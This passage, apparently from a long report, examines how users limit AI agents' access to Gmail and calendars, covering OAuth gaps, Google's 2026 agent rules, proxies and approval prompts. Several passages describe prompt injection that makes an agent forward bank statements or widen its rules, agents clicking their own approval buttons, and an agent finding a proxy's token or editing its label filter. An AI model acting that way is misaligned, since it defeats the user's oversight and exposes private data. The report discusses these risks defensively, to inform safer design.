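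They also measured how much the extra agent relations slow a service down. They built 13 artificial datasets, eight modelled on Google Drive and five on Slack, and ran 1,000 operations on each with and without the agent relations. On the largest dataset, which had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the agent relations and 5.3 without them. The mean rose more, to 2.2 times its value without them, because some checks were much slower.

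Part of the slowdown may come from adding new relations, which made up a fifth of the operations in the runs with agents. The runs without agents only checked permissions. A delay of a few milliseconds would hardly matter when an agent takes seconds to choose its next step. The tests involved no real users or working agents, so they can't show whether people would set up the relations correctly.

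### What the IETF draft says is missing

The draft by Chen and colleagues that describes Alice's picnic also lists six major gaps in how OAuth handles agents. The list is from version 03, dated 25 August 2026. The IETF listed the July version as an individual draft, and the August version still has an individual draft's style of name, so it doesn't represent a position of the IETF or its OAuth working group.

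| Gap in OAuth | Closest thing users have improvised |
|---|---|
| Users approve permissions at the start, not as the task develops | Sharing one message or calendar at a time |
| An agent has no standard way to pause and ask the user | Invitations and drafts that wait for an answer |
| Tokens can't securely represent a chain of several agents | Nothing comparable |
| No standard command revokes everything for one task, user or application | Closing an account opened for one job |
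| A grant covers one application, not a group working together | Nothing comparable |
| No standard proof that a user approved a particular action | An accepted invitation, which records a yes to one event |

The two rows marked "nothing comparable" concern several agents working together. Vo, Hansson and the other users described earlier mostly wanted to limit a single assistant. Chen and colleagues work for China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese domain registry CNNIC, and many of their examples are business processes, such as an insurance claim that passes through four agents. They drew on industry trends rather than a study of users, so neither list fully covers what people need.

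Maya has overlooked the other people named in her airline confirmations, perhaps including her mother, and she approves the agent's access for all of them. Chen and colleagues call such a person a "data subject" and observe that OAuth has no common way to record that the data is about someone else, or who permitted access to it. Workarounds don't help, since forwarding a confirmation also shares the other travelers' details without asking them.

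The six gaps don't cover some of the needs behind the workarounds. Maya wants the school or the airline to see that a message came from an agent. Under the draft, services should be able to tell an agent from its user, but that wouldn't help someone who only receives an email. The six gaps also leave out protecting her original messages and starting the agent with no access, but ordinary email accounts already provide both.

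Selecting messages by sender isn't among the six gaps either. Chen and colleagues praise RFC 9396 for allowing this kind of detail, so OAuth could already express the limit Maya wants from Gmail. They object that the software has to know the details when it makes the request. If her flight is cancelled and a partner airline rebooks her, the new confirmation will come from a different sender and the agent will need new permission. They suggest letting users approve a range in advance, such as up to $100 of picnic supplies within ten miles, and having the server check each specific request against it. Maya could approve "this airline and its partners", if someone maintained a list of partners.

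The draft also describes a workaround. Dana wants her agent to file notes in a service that has no consent screen, so she copies an API key, a kind of password for software, into the agent's settings. The key gives the agent access to everything in her account and has no expiry date. Unlike Maya's workarounds, which narrow an agent's access, this one widens it, because Dana had no other way to connect. Chen and colleagues conclude that in such cases the user, not the agent, should start the request and choose the limits and duration. Maya already does something similar when she shares a calendar.

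Engineers from companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta propose applying or extending existing standards for agents instead of defining new protocols (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, July 2026 draft). This seems reasonable for Maya's task, since RFC 9396 can already describe nearly all of it. The case for new protocols is stronger when chains of agents cross several companies.

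### Will people write and read detailed rules?

Many people approve consent screens without reading them, and more detail could make this worse. Chen and colleagues describe a home with hundreds of connected devices, where a precise consent screen might list thousands of permissions. Most people would find three JSON objects harder to read than "view your email messages".

They may not have to read them. Maya can already choose a calendar, a person and an access level from Google's sharing menus, and a provider could build a request from similar choices. Services could also remember earlier answers. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a system that applies a user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining cases to an assistant, which can ask the user. Maya would still have to make the first few decisions with some care.

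### What if the model misreads the request?

South and colleagues leave testing the translation step to future work, so their paper doesn't report how often it fails. Even a low error rate per rule would add up. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each of Maya's six rules right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only about 89% of the time.

Reviewing the rules should catch some mistakes, but South and colleagues accept that users will miss subtle ones and that longer policies are harder to check. Translation also gives attackers a new target, because a hidden instruction might cause the model to write broader rules than Maya asked for. Keeping her description of the limits separate from the agent's ordinary conversations would reduce this risk. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar precaution in Conseca, a system that derives rules only from information designated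 as trusted.

The main argument for translation is that without it, the agent's only limit is a sentence in its instructions, which the model has to interpret before every action and could get wrong each time. A written rule stays the same until someone changes it. Maya can inspect it, and if she finds on the third day that it lets in the airline's adverts, she can fix it once.

### Will services agree on what the rules mean?

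Under RFC 9396, each service defines its own authorization types. One email company might call the airline limit `sender_domain` and another `from`, and an agent that works with both would have to learn both names. The standard also defines no general way to compare two requests. Permission to write might include permission to read on one service but not on another, so software can't always tell whether one request covers less access than another.

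*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a June draft by an engineer at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a partial solution. Services would publish machine-readable descriptions of their request types. If an agent's permission were too narrow, the service's response could specify the exact permission the agent needed. An agent that tried to read a hotel confirmation could then request access to that one message without guessing which fields to use.

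A published description can make fields easier to use without fully defining them. It could specify that `sender_domain` takes text, but one service might treat "airline.example" as including mail from "offers.airline.example" while another might not. If Maya switched email providers, the same rule might start letting in adverts.

Agreement would matter less if one large provider that hosts both mail and calendars defined its own types, because agent developers would have a good reason to support them. South and colleagues' credentials need more cooperation, because each service has to trust the identity provider and enforce the limits in the delegation token. Maya's filter needs only a feature that Gmail already has.

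### Does permission to act ensure good judgment?

Designers have to test for two kinds of failure. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the job badly, as Polly did with the basketball schedule. An agent can also complete its task but exceed its authority, as Zhou and Zhang warn.

Chen and colleagues worry about "silent execution within a valid grant", where an agent that already has permission does something serious or irreversible without triggering a new request. They want the user to approve each such action, with the approval tied to details such as the park, the date and the price. An agent that controls a browser can click "Approve" itself, so they suggest confirmation on a phone or with a fingerprint.

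Permission systems also tend to check each action separately, so Maya's agent could propose 200 events in an afternoon and every proposal would pass. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems. The problem gets harder when agents work for different companies. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user sets a total budget of 100 for a trip, and a flight agent and a hotel agent each stay within it but together spend more.

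Careful permissions can at least limit the damage from a mistake. Maya's agent can only propose events, so a wrong time does no harm until somebody accepts it. But if the flight leaves at 6:10 in the morning and the agent proposes leaving for the airport at four in the afternoon, each of these designs would allow the proposal, and Maya would have to notice the mistake herself.

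## Do the new platform controls make the workarounds unnecessary?

Maya can't use most of these proposed designs yet, but Google introduced its own controls for agents in November 2026. These make it easier to have an agent draft an email without sending it. However, they don't let Maya limit the agent to the school's mail, so she still has a reason to forward those messages.

Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (24 November 2026) announces the general release of two ways to connect an agent. Google's MCP servers offer ready-made tools for eight products, including Gmail and Calendar. Google runs the servers, so web-based agents can call them directly. The Workspace CLI is a command-line tool for agents that run on a user's own computer or a virtual machine, as OpenClaw often does.

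From 1 February 2027, agents will have to use these tools instead of the programming interfaces that ordinary apps use. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the rule from a new addendum to Google's developer terms. The rule covers any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent". An agent's calls to the older interfaces will still work, but they will breach the terms, and Google will hold the agent to the lowest usage limits even if its developer has paid for more. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* (Faisal, 2026) says in its introduction that Google is shutting off direct access, but later describes the same usage limits.

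It is less clear whether the CLI satisfies the rule. Faisal says it does, but the sentence Smith quotes mentions only "a Google MCP". Billing for heavy use starts on 1 April 2027.

### What can an agent do with the Gmail server?

The nine tools Google listed for the Gmail server in August let an agent search and read mail, create and list drafts, and manage labels, but not send anything. Smith's list from 26 November also includes tools for trash and spam. According to a Google page that Smith found, there were also tools for sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts, but these "require partner access". Google had reportedly changed that wording by the next day, so it's unclear who can use the sending tools or when other developers will get them. Anthropic already advertises sending and replying as features of its Google connector for Claude.

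For now, the public server gives Maya something close to the drafts-only permission that Gmail lacks. Its setup guide still has developers register gmail.compose, a scope that allows sending, but the server offers no tool for it. In effect, there is now a third limit:

what the agent can do = (token's scopes) ∩ (account's rights) ∩ (server's tools)

The third limit applies only while the agent uses the server. If the agent's software used the same token with Gmail's older interface, it could apparently send the draft.

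The limit could also disappear without Maya noticing. Google advertises that agents that look up the available tools as they run will get improvements automatically. If Google opened the sending tools to everyone, an agent that already had gmail.compose might be able to use them without Maya seeing a new consent screen. A scope that covered only drafts would prevent this.

The server also does some jobs worse than forwarding. Suppose Maya could either connect her own account to the server or forward the school's mail to an agent's mailbox at another provider.

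| Job | Gmail server, on Maya's account | Forwarding to another provider |
|---|---|---|
| Find last year's trip price | Yes | Only if she forwards the old message |
| Open an attached permission slip | No | Yes |
| Learn about new mail at once | No, it has to keep checking | Yes, if the provider sends alerts |
| Read her bank statements | Yes | No |

Revising a draft is also awkward because, as Smith points out, the agent has to create a second draft and leave the first one behind. If Maya has the agent correct the date in a reply to the school, she will find both versions in her drafts folder and could send the wrong one.

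### Do the rules cover home-made agents?

Lane (2026), in *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP*, says Google emailed anyone with an active Workspace developer project about the change. That would include people who had registered a home-made agent with Google, as Vo did, as well as large companies.

Smith thinks the definitions plausibly cover a personal script that passes an inbox to a language model, but Google hasn't directly addressed hobby use. The wording Smith quotes is about what drives the software and makes no exception for an agent that uses its own account.

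| Set-up | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A backup script with no AI in it | No, according to Google |
| A personal script that gives the user's mail to a model | Probably |
| An agent that uses Google's programming interface on its own Gmail account | Probably |
| An agent that opens its own Gmail account with an app password | Unclear, since the rule belongs to the terms for Google's programming interfaces |
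| A Gmail filter that forwards mail to an agent at another provider | Apparently not, since the agent never uses a Google token |

The third row matters most for people who copied Vo's arrangement. An agent like Polly could still read its own Gmail account, but without partner access it could only draft replies, and someone would have to open its mailbox to send them. The Calendar server can create events, so the agent should still be able to invite Maya to the parents' evening. It can't create or share a calendar, so she would have to set up the separate basketball calendar herself.

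An agent with a mailbox at another provider would avoid these limits. Google's rule may therefore make forwarding to an outside mailbox a more attractive workaround.

Developers can't avoid the rule by disguising an agent as ordinary software, because the addendum forbids it. Google can cut off the tool or suspend the developer's account, though Smith doesn't specify which account that is. If Maya builds her own agent, it seems safer to register it from the agent's account than from the one that holds all her mail.

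### Google's security case and the objections to it

Google said it introduced the usage tiers in May to guard against abuse of its programming interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning software copying out far more data than anyone intended. Google's own servers help with the second danger because some of their tools return a summary instead of the raw data. The servers also give Google one place to log what agents do and ask for confirmation.

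Google also makes developers responsible for guarding against prompt injection. They must screen what goes into and comes out of the model, using either Google's Model Armor service or their own method. If they use their own, they have to document it so that users can accept the risk. A person who builds an agent for private use is both the developer and the user, so she would have to do the screening and accept the risk herself. If she uses Model Armor and turns on logging, it records everything it checks, which can create a new copy of her mail.

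The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the controls could make it harder to build agents that use their business data. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calls the new system a "toll gate" and notes that Google's own assistant, Gemini, already has access. Parekh expects the rules to be an opening position in a negotiation over who gets paid.

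Google could have both motives, and charging for access doesn't make its logs less useful. The partner arrangement is harder to assess. If partners pass stricter security checks, Google has a reason to let them send email before others can. But Smith says Google hasn't explained who qualifies, so outsiders can't tell whether it chooses partners for their safety or their size.

The prices could also encourage forwarding. Parekh gives a range of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, and gabrielanhaia writes in *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* that charges for paid use start with the first call. An agent that checks Gmail every five minutes makes 105,120 requests a year, which would cost between $10.51 and $52.56 per customer. By comparison, Google's security assessment cost 13.5 cents per customer in the earlier example of a product with 5,000 customers.

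Most developers may never pay these prices, because Google expected fewer than 1% to need more than the standard tier. Google also says that its servers will simplify the security assessment, which would remove one reason for small companies to ask for forwarded mail. It is too early to know whether the prices will encourage more workarounds than the simpler assessment prevents.

### Who can tell that an agent is acting?

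Anyone who connects an agent to Google's servers through a user's sign-in must now tick a setting called "Use this client for an AI-powered agent", where "client" means an application's registered identity. Google rejects requests from clients without the setting, and tells developers whose app also has ordinary features to register a separate client for the agent. Google can then tell when a request comes from an agent. Chen and colleagues found that OAuth has no standard way to show this.

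The setting depends on developers declaring their agents honestly. It also can't be applied to service accounts with domain-wide delegation, which Google's servers accept anyway. These accounts can act as anyone in an organisation, so Google doesn't require a declaration for the software with the broadest access. It relies on administrators to control that software.

None of this helps the school. To have the agent write under its own name, Maya still needs to give it a separate account.

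Microsoft gives organisations a more complete version of that workaround. An administrator can give an agent its own mailbox and its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system. Colleagues can then write to the agent and see its name on its replies. If Outlook's folder sharing works with these accounts as it does with a human assistant's, a manager could share one folder of mail with the agent and keep the rest private. The agent would then have the visible identity and narrow access that Maya improvised with a second Gmail account.

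Google offers developers on its cloud service a stronger identity for agents, though it doesn't include a mailbox. Each agent gets its own cryptographic credential, and Google ties access tokens to that identity, which should make a copied token much less useful to a thief. A service can use the credential to verify which agent is calling, both when the agent acts for itself and when it acts for a user.

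### Can a proxy show the agent only the school's mail?

Google's servers give an agent the same permissions as the user who connects it, and they don't let Maya limit the agent to one sender or label.

A proxy can add the missing limit. It is a program that sits between the agent and Gmail and decides which messages to pass on. *Gmail MCP Server*, a page on the MCP directory Glama, describes a third-party server with a setting for allowed labels. Maya could have a Gmail filter put the label "School" on the school's messages, including old ones, and then give the proxy this setting:

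```
allowed_labels=School
```

When the agent requests a list of messages, the proxy returns only those with an allowed label. It checks the label again when the agent tries to read a message. The agent can look up last year's trip, which it couldn't do with a forwarding rule, and Maya doesn't need a second mailbox for copies.

She has to choose the labels carefully, because a message gets through if it has any one of them. Adding "INBOX" would let in nearly everything that arrives.

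The proxy also needs its own access to Gmail. No Gmail scope limits access to particular labels, so the proxy holds a token for much more mail than it shows the agent. If both run on the same computer, the agent might find that token. It might also be able to change the list of labels, which is part of the address in its own configuration file. Maya would do better to run the proxy where the agent can't read or edit its files.

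Under Google's new rule, a proxy that uses Gmail's older interface on behalf of an agent would seem to breach the terms from February, because the addendum's definitions, according to Smith, include a "connector, proxy, command line interface, or third-party service". The proxy's developer could put the filter in front of Google's MCP server instead, but would have to check every message in a thread, because Google's reading tool fetches whole threads.

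A user who registers her own agent can at least withhold permission to edit her calendars. Google's general setup guide lists three calendar scopes, all read-only, while its separate Calendar guide includes one for editing. Neither set of scopes limits the agent to the family calendar, whereas sharing only that calendar does.

### Do approval prompts work like invitations and drafts?

Google's servers can ask for confirmation before a sensitive action. They use a feature that the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) calls elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question while it is handling a request. It works roughly like this:

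1. The agent calls a tool.
2. Google's server pauses and sends a form to the agent's software.
3. The software shows Maya the form.
4. Her answer goes back to the server, which carries out the action or stops.

If a prompt showed an email's recipients, Maya could stop the attack described in the first section, in which a stranger tells her agent to forward her bank statements. She could notice an unfamiliar address even if she didn't read the whole message.

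The third step depends on the agent's software. Nuxt, which publishes a toolkit for building MCP servers, warns developers that the user's software displays the form and may not support it. A developer could also program a home-made agent to answer "yes" without asking anybody. The protocol has another mode that sends the user to an outside web page, so that the sensitive exchange doesn't pass through the agent's software, but Google's guide describes the form version.

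*Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) has a good test for such systems. Three teams may each say that their agent needs human approval. The first team's agent shows a message in a chat app but doesn't wait for the answer. The second team's agent accepts a yes-or-no value that the calling software fills in itself. Only the third team's agent stops before the action and continues when an identified person has decided. Bertram explains how to build the third kind with Microsoft's Foundry service, where the developer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. By this test, Google's prompt could be a real approval in one app, while another app could fill in the answer itself.

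Frequent prompts lead people back to approving requests without reading them. Glama's *Gmail Elicitation System Test Suite* documents a third-party server that prompts the user only when the recipient isn't on a trusted list. If the list contained the school and Maya's husband, a prompt about a message to a stranger would stand out. But the agent could still send the school the wrong thing without asking.

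Drafts and invitations are less convenient but depend less on the agent's software. A draft stays in Maya's mailbox until she sends it, and she can read it there even if the agent has crashed. She doesn't have to decide while the agent is waiting.

### What happens after the user disconnects?

The addendum covers copied data, which revoking a token does not delete. Smith reports that developers may process Workspace data only for "active, user-authorized tasks" and must delete it when the user disconnects. Google can also limit how long developers keep "Google Technical Information" to 30 days. The definition includes memory indexes, user profiles and embeddings (lists of numbers that help software find related text).

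This seems to cover the kind of leftover data that would worry Maya, such as a profile recording that her daughter has an appointment every Thursday. The 30-day limit would also affect useful features. Smith's example is an assistant that indexes an inbox to answer questions about last year's contracts. Its developer would have to rebuild the index every month or drop it.

But this duty is part of Google's contract with the developer, and Maya can't check whether the developer complies. Google can cut off a company that breaks the rules, but only if it finds out. Forwarding only the messages she is willing to share still gives her more certainty, because the developer never receives the rest.

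Google's setup guide also describes a way to make access expire, but as a fault to fix. If an agent's software doesn't request lasting access, Google doesn't give it a refresh token, and the user has to sign in again about every hour. That might be ideal for an agent that Maya uses on Sunday evenings to plan the week, though it would be tiresome for one that watches an inbox all day.

Password managers can set a similar limit on websites. 1Password for Claude releases a login for one session, whereas Brandon Gell's agent Zosia can fetch the Amazon password from its folder at any time. A one-session login reduces how long an agent can act, but during the session the agent can probably do anything the website lets the user do. Many websites also keep a browser logged in for weeks, so the software must sign out or delete the browser's login data when the agent has finished.

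### Which controls can an individual use?

Many of the strongest controls belong to administrators. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) describes agent identities, access management and human approval settings in a no-code agent builder. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a control centre where administrators can find usage reports and rules against data leaks. The records that would help explain a failed connection are also in an administrator tool.

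| Need | Control | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Google's setting for AI-powered agents | Anyone who registers the software |
| Identity | Microsoft's agent accounts; agent identities in Workspace Studio | Organisations, through an administrator |
| Selection | Proxy that filters by label | Anyone able to run one |
| Selection | Google's data protection rules | Administrators |
| Proposal | Google's approval prompts | Users whose agent software displays them |
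| Proposal | Human approval settings in Workspace Studio | Administrators |
| Revocation | Deletion after disconnection | Any user can disconnect, but the developer has to delete the data |
| Revocation | Login for one session | People who use a password manager that offers it |

These descriptions come mostly from the companies that sell the products, so they are better evidence of what each control is supposed to do than of how often it works. The proxy is the only selection control in the table that an individual can use. To get it, Maya would have to run a small server and keep its token away from her agent, and she may have to replace it in February. That is more work than setting up her Gmail filter, which took four steps.
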